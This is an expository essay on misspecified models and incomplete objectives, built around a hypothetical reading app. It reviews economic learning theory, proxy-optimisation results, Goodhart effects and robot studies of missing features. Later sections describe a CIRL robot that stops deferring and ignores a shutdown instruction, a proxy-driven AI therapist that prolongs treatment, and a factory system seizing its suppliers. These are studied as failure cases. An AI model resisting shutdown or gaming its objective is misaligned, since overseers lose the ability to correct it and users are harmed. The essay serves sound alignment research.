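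These guarantees depend on how the learner compares models. The *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"* (Ba, 2025) considers a learner who judges each model by its best hypothesis instead of the average. When outcomes are continuous, not even the true model then persists against every rival, whatever the threshold, because a rival with enough hypotheses can always fit the noise.

Too many rival models can cause a similar problem even with averages. Suppose there are 22 equally likely outcomes and 22 rivals, each of which gives a different outcome a probability close to 1. Whichever outcome occurs first, one rival gave it about 21 times the probability that the true model did, so a learner with a threshold of 20 will switch to that rival. In Ba's example she then takes an action for which all the models make the same predictions, so she never learns that her original model was right.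 A threshold higher than the number of rivals prevents this.

A comparison also requires someone to think of the rival model. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) report in *Which misspecifications persist?* that Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel found that people who saw evidence they could not explain made small adjustments and did not usually arrive at the correct model. Professionals may not look very hard either. In *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025) reviewed recent articles in the *American Economic Review* that used a common estimation method and found little formal testing of whether the models were right. They take this as a sign that economists widely accept that their models are wrong.

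For the reading app, the rival model would also need the text of the articles, because a model that includes tone fits B's choices no better than one that omits it when topic scores are the only data.

### Selection by results

Developers often keep whichever version of a system performs best, without asking which model is closest to the truth. Fudenberg and Lanzani study this kind of selection in a theory where each generation fits its models to data from the previous one, and models spread when they lead to actions with better results. They ask what happens when a few members of the population adopt a broader model.

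A broader model can fit the data better and still lead to worse actions. Suppose a company runs thousands of copies of a primitive reading app that assumes topics don't matter. All copies show a general feed in which topic match and calmness both average zero and have a correlation of 0.5. A topic feed is available for a small fee, but under the app's assumption it isn't worth buying. The user's ratings are still topic match + 2 × calmness + noise.

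In a few copies, the company now tries a version that records topic match. On the data from the general feed, the new version learns a weight of 2 for topic match and cuts the average squared error from 8 to 4. It predicts an average rating of 2 for the topic feed, where topic match is 1, and switches to it. But the articles in that feed are shrill, with an average calmness of −1, so the real average rating is 1 − 2 = −1, compared with 0 for the general feed. If the company selects by ratings, it will drop the new version and keep the old one, which records less about the user.

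Fudenberg and Lanzani show that a self-confirming equilibrium resists every such change because no broader model fits the equilibrium data better. The app that always shows the topic feed is in this position, since a version that also recorded tone could keep showing the same feed. Equilibria in which the model fits the data imperfectly are more vulnerable. If one action is clearly best under every best-fit hypothesis, small extensions of the model change nothing, but dropping a whole assumption may lead to a different action, which can be better or worse. In some equilibria, the newcomers also help indirectly by trying an action that the others avoided and producing data that lead the others to change.

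When learners affect each other's results, even the correct model may lose. Fudenberg and Lanzani attribute this finding to He and Libgober, whose *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (2025) concerns competition between models in games. Ba explains that in such settings a player with a misspecified model can draw wrong conclusions that happen to be profitable.

### Suspecting that every model is wrong

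All these learners trust whichever model they are using. Model builders sometimes suspect that their models are wrong, and Hansen and Sargent (2001) point out that the people described by those models might have the same suspicion. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent whose suspicion grows when her models fit badly. For each model q in her set, she values an action a at

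min over p of { E_p[payoff of a] + KL(p‖q)/λ }

and then averages these values over her beliefs about q. The formula describes an imaginary opponent who replaces q with a less favorable distribution p, but pays a penalty for moving far from q. When λ is close to zero, the penalty is huge and she trusts her models. When λ is large, she prepares for the worst. If payoffs follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the average payoff minus λ/2 times the variance.

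Lanzani recommends setting λ in proportion to the average misfit per observation, measured by how much better a wide set of alternative distributions fits the data than the agent's best model does. With a suitable constant, this rule guarantees the agent almost the payoff of the safest action in the long run, even if all its models are wrong. When one of the models is nearly right, the agent loses little beyond what even a correct model can lose from too little experimentation. In some problems, any rule that reacts much more strongly or much more weakly to misfit lacks one of these two properties. An agent that reacts too weakly and settles on an action whose results it cannot fully explain ends up in an ordinary Berk-Nash equilibrium, as if it had never doubted its models, while one that reacts too strongly ends up planning for the worst case.

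Lanzani's tax example shows how suspicion can help. A worker can earn 1 with no effort, at an average tax rate of 25%, or earn 2 at an average rate of 50%, with effort equivalent to losing 0.4 of income. Earning less is better, because it leaves her with 0.75 after tax and effort instead of 0.6. But she thinks the tax rate is the same at every income. If she works hard and pays 50%, she concludes that earning less would leave only 0.5, so she keeps working hard.

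The tax rate also varies randomly with a variance of 1, but her model assumes 2, which gives a divergence of about 0.097 per observation. If λ is twice the divergence, she subtracts about 0.19 from the value of earning less and 0.77 from the value of working hard, because her tax bill varies more when she works hard. She then switches to earning less and stays there. If λ only equals the divergence, neither choice is stable. But Lanzani also gives an example in which suspicion makes a bias worse.

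The worker suspects her model only when it visibly misfits the data, and here it does so only because she guessed wrong about the noise. If she also estimated the noise variance, her model would fit the tax bills for hard work perfectly, λ would fall to zero, and she would go back to working too hard. Lanzani's rule also wouldn't make the reading app cautious if the app always shows the topic feed, because its prediction for that feed is exactly right.

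## What optimisation does to values missing from the objective

Suppose the reading app could commission articles as well as choose among existing ones. It would request articles that match the user's topics as closely as possible and, because it has no record of tone, would never pay a writer to keep an article calm. If calm writing takes time that a writer could spend making an article more topical, the articles will become less calm, even though the app's objective doesn't include calmness.

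The AI researcher Stuart Russell described the general pattern informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He warned that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when this happens and when it leaves people worse off.

### A model of an incomplete objective

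In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and a person wants more of each. Her true utility U(s) therefore rises with every attribute. Two things limit which states are possible:

- A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the resources are in full use, raising one attribute means lowering another.
- A floor bᵢ below which attribute i cannot fall.

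The system optimises a *proxy objective*, a stand-in for the person's values. This proxy increases with each attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L attributes. As the system gradually changes the world, its proxy score approaches the maximum the constraint allows.

By Theorem 1, if the state converges, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy score, so the state could not have been the final one. The argument holds however much the person cares about the omitted attribute.

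The theorem doesn't show that she loses overall, because her gains on the other attributes might be worth more to her.

### Four attributes and a fixed budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content platform whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention and screen space. We can add a floor of zero for each attribute and a starting state of (1, 1, 7, 7), as if the platform had been showing posts in chronological order.

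The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. On real platforms too, revenue is much easier to measure than well-being. Suppose the system raises revenue and engagement equally, taking the resources equally from diversity and well-being. When the first two are each at x, the other two are each at √(50 − x²).

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
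|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation raises utility until x = 5, where utility reaches its maximum. After that, utility falls faster and faster. It falls by about 1.9 points as the proxy gains its last 0.14 points. The system's measurements don't reveal the peak in utility, since revenue and engagement rise both before and after it.

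Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as ∂U/∂sᵢ divided by ∂C/∂sᵢ, which is roughly how much utility a unit of resources adds when spent on that attribute. In this example it is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, a unit adds 0.5 through revenue and 0.07 through well-being, so moving resources from well-being to revenue raises utility. At x = 5, a unit adds 0.1 through any of the four attributes. Beyond that point, utility falls because the system keeps moving resources to attributes where they add less.

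An incomplete objective can still leave the designers better off. If the proxy is a plain sum of three attributes, the system ends with each of them at 5.8 and a utility of 17.3, up from 16. If the proxy includes only one attribute, utility falls to 10.

### When the loss has no limit

The platform's losses are limited because no attribute can fall below zero. In any version of the model, utility is lowest when every attribute is at its minimum, so losses can be unlimited only if at least one attribute can fall without limit.

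Theorem 2 says when such losses are certain. Call a state acceptable if it is possible and has a utility of at least u. The theorem's condition is that, ignoring the floors, the set of acceptable states is compact for every u, which means that it contains its boundary and no attribute can run off to infinity in either direction while utility stays at u or more. If and only if this holds, then for any u, any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, there is a floor for that attribute low enough that optimisation eventually drives utility down to u or below. (If the proxy score keeps fluctuating instead of settling, utility returns to such levels again and again.)

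The proof starts from the acceptable state with the highest proxy score, which exists because the set of acceptable states is compact. If the omitted attribute is above its floor, the system can reduce it slightly and slightly increase an attribute in the proxy, which gives a higher proxy score than any acceptable state has. A system that approaches the highest possible score must therefore eventually exceed the score of every acceptable state, and its state is then unacceptable. Conversely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the set is not compact, there is a proxy and a path along which the proxy rises as far as it can while utility keeps returning to at least u.

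Suppose that every unit of revenue uses up half a unit of well-being. Well-being then falls forever, but total utility rises forever, so the condition fails. Suppose instead that revenue of r uses up r² units of well-being. The net change in utility is r − r², which is +0.25 at r = 0.5, −90 at r = 10 and −9,900 at r = 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that their condition holds under three assumptions: as each attribute grows, its sensitivity never rises, and shrinks towards zero; utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, one per attribute; and each unit of any attribute uses at least some fixed minimum of resources.

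The things people value probably cannot fall without limit. But for the theorem to hold for a particular u, such as the person's starting utility, the lower limit only has to be low enough.

### Attributes that do not compete

Both proofs assume that the system gains something by lowering an omitted attribute. Suppose the reader also likes a certain font, which takes no resources to provide. Changing it would not help the app match her topics, so optimising for topics leaves the font as it was.

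Some omitted attributes improve along with the rewarded ones. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give the example of reasoning effort that makes an AI system's answers both more accurate and more coherent, so coherence can improve even when the objective rewards only accuracy. This reduces the neglect of omitted attributes, but they argue that neglect persists as long as some of those attributes are imperfectly correlated with the rewarded ones.

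An attribute that seems unrelated to the task may still compete with it. *New paper* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2015) describes a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in which an agent cares about only some regions of the universe. The agent nearly always takes resources from the other regions too, provided they are useful enough to make up for the resources used to extract them.

The outcome also depends on whether the system changes the world or only selects from it. In the reading app's original catalogue, the best topic match among 1,000 articles is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the user would rate it about 6.5. Searching a larger catalogue raises that average, and the user's expected rating does not start to fall, partly because the distributions are normal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three regimes for selection by a proxy, which depend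 on how often the true goal and the gap between proxy and goal take extreme values. If extremes are more common in the goal, harder selection keeps helping. As they become relatively more common in the gap, selection first becomes useless and then harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allow the gap to depend on the goal. They find that this dependence does not change the nature of the effect when extremes are rare in both, but also construct a case with a heavy-tailed gap in which over-optimisation occurs.

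An objective can also ask for a fixed amount instead of as much as possible. If the platform's designers had told the system to bring the proxy to 10 and stop, they would have reached the best state, though to choose 10 they would have had to know about diversity and well-being. In *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, Stuart Armstrong argues that modest targets carry a risk of their own. Suppose a factory system must make 15 widgets and loses the square of any deviation. Its expected loss is

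variance of output + (average output − 15)²

The system can bring the average to 15 by ordinary means, but it can keep reducing the variance by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers.

### Limiting side effects

One of the two remedies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is to make the system hold every omitted attribute at its current level. The proxy then measures how much the mentioned attributes are worth to the person given those levels, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility and optimisation can no longer do harm.

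Holding the values missing from the objective fixed may not help either. Suppose a platform's resources are in full use, with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. If the proxy mentions only revenue and engagement, and the other two stay fixed, revenue and engagement cannot rise together, so the system cannot raise utility. If the proxy mentions revenue and diversity instead, the system can move both to 5 and raise utility from 16 to 18.

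To apply this remedy exactly, the system would have to recognise attributes that nobody listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede is difficult. Practical versions penalise change in general. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most of them in the form

reward = specified reward − λ × deviation from a baseline

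and show that someone has to make a judgement about each part:

- **The baseline.** A common choice is what would happen if the system did nothing, but for a car on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash.
- **The deviation.** If a chemical plant's penalty counts the mass of waste, the system may choose a reaction that produces little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless.
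- **The strength λ.** A high value can stop the system from acting and a low one can permit the damage. A designer who lowers λ in steps may jump straight from one to the other.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that the designer must still specify which changes are bad, and can get that wrong too. For the reading app, a penalty on changes in topic match would not reflect that the commissioned articles had become shrill.

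Another approach is to preserve options. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers a system that will learn the true objective only after a delay, and shows that until then it should keep its ability to pursue a wide range of plausible objectives. This does not require a list of omitted attributes, but someone has to decide which objectives are plausible. If none of them involves tone, the system will preserve the option of offering calm articles only by chance.

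### Updating the objective

Their other remedy is to let a person check the state of the world at regular intervals and either send a new proxy or switch the system off. This alone guarantees nothing, because between two checks the system could destroy any amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. In the worst case, the best policy is therefore to switch it off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it never changes attributes more than its gain in the proxy requires. It can still lower diversity, but only as much as it needs to in order to raise revenue or engagement. The person should then build the proxy from the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities. Near the current state, any gain in this proxy also raises utility, because resources move from attributes where they add less utility to attributes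 where they add more. Repeating this steadily raises her utility until the highest sensitivities, including that of at least one attribute outside the proxy, are equal.

The guarantee holds only if the system moves slowly compared with the checks and does not interfere with the designers' ability to update it. On the platform, designers who checked at x = 4 would find a utility of 19.7, with revenue and engagement still the most sensitive attributes, so they would rightly let the system continue. If they next checked at x = 7, utility would be back at 16. They could have the resources moved back, but the platform would have been worse in the meantime. A reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, found it interesting that the frequency of updates matters even when every change is reversible.

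The two remedies work best together. At each check, the person puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the system holds the others fixed. The platform could first move revenue and diversity to 5, for a utility of 18, and then move engagement and well-being to 5, for a utility of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best possible state if utility has non-increasing marginal returns and the resource constraint is convex.

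All of this requires the person to know how sensitive the omitted attributes are. She can know this in the model because she knows everything she values but cannot fit it all into the objective. An editor who has never thought about tone, however, can see that topic match is improving but cannot rank it against tone. A reader who finds the articles unpleasant can still stop using the app, even if she cannot say why.

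### Partly aligned systems

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system optimises only the proxy, whereas Wang and Huang study one that also gives some weight to what its designer wants. This system divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which the designer evaluates. If λ is the share of the system's objective that comes from the evaluation (a different λ from the one in the penalty above), an unevaluated dimension keeps only 1 − λ of its proper weight.

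They prove that unevaluated dimensions never get more effort than they should, and generally get less. Suppose two dimensions are equally important, quality is the square root of effort, and the evaluation covers one of them and weights it correctly. Ideally, each would get half the effort. At λ = 0.5 the unevaluated dimension gets 20%, which lowers total quality by only about 5%, and at λ = 0.9 it gets 1%. As in Theorem 1, the omitted dimension gets too little, but here it reaches its minimum only as λ approaches 1.

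### Rewarding a means as an end

An objective can also go badly wrong without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) opens with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that takes her choice at face value concludes that she enjoys vegetables, and so treats them as an end when she values them as a means to health.

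They show how much a small error of this kind can matter in a world with three states. In the ordinary state the true reward is 0. From there, a system that tries to advance succeeds with a small probability ε per step and reaches the means, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which pays M and then returns it to the ordinary state. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns an average of

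ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

per step. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.97. Now suppose the proxy is right about the ordinary state and the goal but gives the means a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's. A system that keeps moving has an average proxy reward of about 1.03, while one that stays at the means gets 5 at every step. It will stay there forever, with a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average possible.

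More generally, they consider proxies that mix the true reward with the long-run value of being in each state:

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × long-run value

up to a change of scale and a constant. However small β is, as long as it stays above some fixed positive number, the same disaster follows when M is large enough and ε small enough. The result depends on two properties of the environment: the system cannot visit the rewarding states often, and it can linger in states that lead to them but are unpleasant in themselves. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute. Each success earns proxy reward, and a cure would end the supply.

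This model has no resource constraint on attributes, but time plays a similar role because a step spent at the means is not spent pursuing the goal. Unlike in Theorem 2, the loss per step is limited. The theorem for this model covers only the three-state example, and its authors expect their exact definition of mixing to be too strict for real settings.

### How much a fixed objective has to specify

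In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the same three researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) later asked how much information an objective needs to be safe. They study an agent that knows its environment, is judged only by outcomes and chooses whatever policy maximises a fixed proxy. They compare it with two benchmarks. The first is an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes, such as an untrained robot that falls over and stays down. It is useless but mostly harmless. The second is a highly capable agent that optimises an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes, and it may do much worse. The paper defines a catastrophe as a result below some threshold V† between the two benchmarks' results.

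To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's true preferences:

bits ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ v)

Here KL is the divergence, in bits, between two coins with these probabilities of heads, and v is the average true reward under the best unrelated objective plus half its standard deviation. The number p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. When p is small, the agent probably can't reach a given safe outcome, so the designer has to identify about 1/p safe outcomes rather than one.

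With V† = 0.5 and v = 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the minimum is about 290 megabytes, which is small by the standards of AI training. If p is one in 10¹⁵, it is about 290 terabytes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would be prohibitive for a coding agent, because an outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs, and any particular history is very unlikely to be attainable. That seems right for exact histories, but the theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome gives no information about any other.

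Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's platform is at the opposite extreme. Four weights determine the utility of every state, and a designer could write them down in a few bytes if she knew them and could measure the attributes. Real preferences presumably lie in between. An extension of the theorem assumes that the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. The requirement is still large if the agent is unlikely to be able to reach any given group. The later model also limits rewards to between −1 and 1, so a catastrophe in that model means failing to meet a benchmark rather than an unlimited loss.

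In both models, a moderate amount of optimisation can help where a large amount does harm. The 2026 paper proves that, with any positive amount of information, some proxy combined with a limited degree of optimisation beats the harmless benchmark, provided that some of the best uninformed policies are in fact better than others. The platform's peak at a proxy score of 10 follows the same pattern. Neither result shows how to find the right stopping point from the proxy alone.

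The two papers differ most on updating the objective. Marklund and colleagues' 2026 theorems assume that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest feedback during operation as a possible remedy, but leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating works, but only for an efficient system whose overseer can rank the attributes she left out of the objective.

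## Simulations and robot studies of missing features

Someone who cannot rewrite a system's objective may still be able to give it orders. But a system that has learned from that person's earlier orders may treat a new one as a mistake and do something else, which helps only if the system understands what the person wants. To study what happens when it doesn't, researchers can deliberately leave a feature out of the system's feature set and compare its behaviour with what the person values.

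### When a robot should obey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated a robot that decides whether to follow orders. In each round, a person orders it to take one of ten new actions, and it can take that action or another. Ten features determine how much each action is worth to her. She knows each feature's weight, but the robot has to infer the weights from her orders. She usually orders good actions but makes random errors, as in the noisy-choice model with β = 0.5. The robot finds the weights that make her orders so far most probable and takes the action that looks best under them.

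A robot with the right features eventually does better than one that follows every order, because it learns to recognise the user's mistakes. Extra features make the robot more obedient at first, since it has more ways to explain an order, but they do no lasting harm because it gradually learns that the irrelevant ones have no weight. A robot with missing features obeys too little and can end up doing worse than if it had followed every order.

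The same thing can happen with the reading app if it has no feature for tone. If the user asks for a calm article that only loosely matches her topics, the app can only treat her request as a mistake, so it shows her a shrill article on her favourite topic.

A rough calculation shows how many features the robot can lack before it does better by obeying. Suppose all ten features have a weight of 1 and vary independently, each normally distributed with a variance of 1. The best of ten actions is then worth about 4.9 on average, while the action she orders is worth about 3.4, or 71% as much. A robot with k of the ten features eventually learns their correct relative weights, and the action it chooses is then worth √(k/10) times as much as the best one. That is 95% with nine features, 71% with five and 45% with two. So in the long run this robot should overrule her if it lacks one feature, but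 obey her if it lacks most of them. The more accurate her orders are, the fewer features it can lack before it should obey.

By contrast, Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong assumption about how often she errs makes all of this robot's estimated weights too large or too small by the same factor, so the same action still looks best.

### Checking whether an order makes sense

Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to check for missing features. It obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. Unless its choice matches the order in nearly all ten cases, it assumes that its features are wrong and keeps obeying.

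A single order is usually easy to explain, because the robot only needs some set of weights that makes the ordered action the best one. With one feature, such weights exist for only two of the ten actions, those with the highest and lowest values of that feature. An app that records only topic match can therefore explain a request for the best match or, if the user dislikes her topics, the worst match, but nothing in between. With two features, on average five or six of ten random actions can be best under some weights.

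In the simulations, robots with missing features did better with this check than without it, and robots with complete features did just as well.

The check is not very sensitive, however. With nine features, each of ten random actions is best under some weights, so a robot that lacks only one of the ten features will always pass. This does little harm, since such a robot can disobey without much loss. But a robot with one relevant feature and eight irrelevant ones will also always pass, although it would do much better to obey.

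Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which this kind of check fails completely. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot pursue the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a good action and a bad one, but the robot's model treats the two as the same action. Whenever the robot chooses that action, it does the bad one. During the trial period it predicts her choices perfectly, because its model gives her only one option. As with users A and B, the robot's record contains no trace of the missing distinction. The robot then stops deferring to her and takes the bad action every time. If the good action was to shut down, the robot will never follow an instruction to do so.

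Carey's main examples concern a different error, a reward function with the wrong sign. In the first, this error occurs 10% of the time and the person loses 50 in half of those cases, for an average loss of 2.5 per game. She can never gain more than 2 in a game, so she loses on average whatever orders she gives. A shutdown button does not help if the robot decides whether to respond to it, because the robot is certain that its reward function is correct. If programmers hard-code the response, she can gain 0.9 on average, but only if the robot cannot avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system.

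### Treating noise as a warning

A robot can also look for missing features by asking how noisy the person's behaviour seems. The noisy-choice model usually fixes β in advance. In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β together with the weights θ:

P(θ, β | input) ∝ P(input | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

The input is a movement that the person makes with the robot's arm. If some set of weights explains the movement well, the robot estimates a high β for those weights. If none does, β is low for all of them, which suggests that the robot lacks a feature. Doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so the estimate is meaningful only if the weights have a fixed length, which Bobu and colleagues set to one.

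A low β also protects the robot from learning the wrong weights. At β = 0, every movement is equally likely under every set of weights, so seeing a movement doesn't change the robot's beliefs about the weights. Depending on the task, the robot can then carry on as before or stop and ask the person what she meant.

This calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm, so for pushes the robot uses a shortcut. It assumes that the person first decides how to change the features and then looks for an easy way to do it. Let u be the push she made and u* the gentlest push that would have changed the recorded features in the same way. The effort of a push is ‖u‖², the sum of the squared forces at the arm's k joints, and λ sets how much people dislike effort. The probability of her push is then approximately proportional to

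β^(k/2) × exp(−β·λ·(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β̂ = k / (2λ·(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Suppose the arm has seven joints, λ is 1 and the person's push has an effort of 10. If she pushes almost straight down to bring a cup closer to the table, the gentlest push that lowers the arm as much might have an effort of 9, and β̂ is 3.5. If she pushes the arm sideways, away from her body, and it happens to sink a little, a downward push with an effort of 1 might have lowered it as much. β̂ is then 0.39, which suggests that she was not trying to lower the arm.

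The robot converts β̂ into a probability p that its features can explain the push, and updates its weights by

new weights = old weights − α × p × (features after the push − features before)

The weights here measure cost, and α is the learning rate. If the push reduces the total distance to the table by 2 and α is 0.1, a robot that trusts every push raises the cost of distance by 0.2. With p = 0.1 it raises the cost by only 0.02. (In the full method, p also depends on the new weights and on how much the features changed, so the robot has to solve the equation numerically.)

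To calculate p from β̂, the robot needs typical values of β̂ for when a feature is missing and when it is not. The researchers used pushes they had recorded from 12 people to calculate β̂ with and without the corrected features in the robot's model. β̂ was significantly higher when the model included the relevant feature. The robot can therefore recognise a missing feature partly because the researchers first gave it examples in which they knew what was missing.

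### What happened with real people

In the demonstration study, another 12 people guided a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot used three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It evaluated 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. The researchers compared four situations.

- **The robot had the feature.** When people kept the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. One good demonstration put β at 100. All 12 together put it at about 1, because two people had come too close to the laptop.
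- **The robot lacked the feature.** When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, the robot spread its belief almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β. This is the result that the method is meant to produce.
- **The robot lacked the feature but had a similar one.** The researchers gave the same instruction, and the arm's start and end points stayed the same, but the person began in a different position. Some people's paths now avoided the laptop as well, and from one of these paths the robot became confident that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took a short route past the laptop, which left the robot unsure. With all 12 demonstrations, its confidence was low, but it still slightly favored the laptop.
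- **The robot had the feature, but people found it hard to demonstrate.** To minimise the total distance from the table, a person should lower the cup at once and then move it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, and the robot could not clearly identify what it was for. All 12 together pointed to the right feature.

So β can be low even when no feature is missing, and high when the robot lacks the right one. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. In the last situation, the robot had the feature, but people had a different idea from the robot's of how to stay close to the table.

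The user study, which Bobu and colleagues first published in 2018, tested whether the cautious update helps while the robot is learning. Twelve participants, ten of them with a technical background, pushed the arm to correct its movements. In two tasks it carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each kind of mistake, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant did all four tasks with both the standard and the cautious update, without knowing how either worked. The researchers showed them the correct movement beforehand so that everyone tried to teach the same thing.

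The main measure was regret, the difference in features between the robot's actual movement and the correct one. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, regret was significantly lower with the cautious update (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two updates performed about equally well (p = 0.9991). A second measure was how far the weights travelled during learning, which is longer when the robot keeps revising them. The cautious update shortened this path when the feature was missing (p = 0.0025) and made no significant difference when it was present.

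With the cautious update, participants also reported fewer problems from unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections (p = 0.0046). But they did not rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push meant to correct the cup's angle avoids learning something false about the table but still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

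### Whether more features help

A robot with many hypotheses can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, as happened with the laptop. Bobu and colleagues think this may be the biggest limitation of their method. Milli and colleagues, however, recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Milli and colleagues added surplus features to a complete set, so there was no gap for their robot to detect. Bobu and colleagues worry about a robot that has many features but still lacks one that matters. Adding the missing feature would solve that robot's problem, but adding an irrelevant one may only hide the gap, as the eight irrelevant features did in the check on single orders.

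So it makes sense to add any feature that people might care about, but a larger set needs more varied input to test it. In the demonstration study, a few people took a short route past the laptop, which was enough to cast doubt on the wrong explanation. A robot with 50 features would probably have several that happened to track distance from the person's body, and a few different routes might not rule them all out.

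### Choosing questions with features missing

Providing more input takes effort from people, so some systems use *active learning*, which means choosing the questions whose answers should be most informative. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated how well this works for moral choices such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each simulated person gave every feature of a patient a weight between −1 and 1 and always chose the patient with the higher total. The learner also used a weighted sum, but in some simulations it lacked some of the features. The researchers compared two kinds of active learning with randomly chosen questions, using 50 simulated people in each set-up, and tested the learner on 1,000 new pairs of patients.

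When no features were missing, both kinds of active learning beat random questions. With more features missing, all three methods were less accurate after 30 questions, and active learning had a smaller advantage.

No method of choosing questions can avoid the loss of accuracy. Suppose that all features are equally important and independent, and that the differences between patients follow a normal distribution. A learner with perfect weights for k of d features will then predict

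1/2 + arcsin(√(k/d))/π

of the person's choices. This is 90% with nine out of ten features and 75% with half of them, even though the simulated people never make random errors.

The advantage probably shrinks because one of the two active methods picks the pair that its current weights rate as closest to a tie. A missing feature is most likely to decide the answer on such a pair, so the answer gives the learner less information about the features it has.

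The size of the effect also seems consistent with Keswani and colleagues' results on random noise. In their simulations, feature values run from 1 to 10, so if all values are equally common, omitting one feature adds unexplained variation with an average variance of about 5.5. When they instead kept all the features and added random noise with a variance of 4, the better active method still outperformed random questions after as few as 20 questions. One missing feature is therefore only slightly worse than noise this method can handle, but several are much worse.

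In these simulations, neither the learner nor anyone else checks for missing features, and Keswani and colleagues point out that most possible repairs require someone to know beforehand what is wrong. The set-up also fits some applications better than others. In a questionnaire, the person and the learner see the same description of each patient, so a feature can be missing only if people read more into the description than it contains. Missing features are more likely when a system learns from the real decisions of doctors who have met their patients.

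### Teaching the robot a new feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot uses the same estimate of β to detect a missing feature. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot stops learning from the correction and asks the person to teach it the feature through *feature traces*. To give one, she moves the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the robot about the laptop, for example, she starts with the cup above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance.

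Each trace provides many comparisons because its positions are in order. The average trace in the experiments had 39 positions, giving 741 pairs in which the earlier position should have more of the feature than the later one. The robot trains a small neural network to assign each position a value that fits these pairs. The training uses the Bradley-Terry model, so the person's movement doesn't have to be perfectly steady. The robot then adds the network to its features with a weight of zero and returns to the original correction, which it can now use to set the weight.

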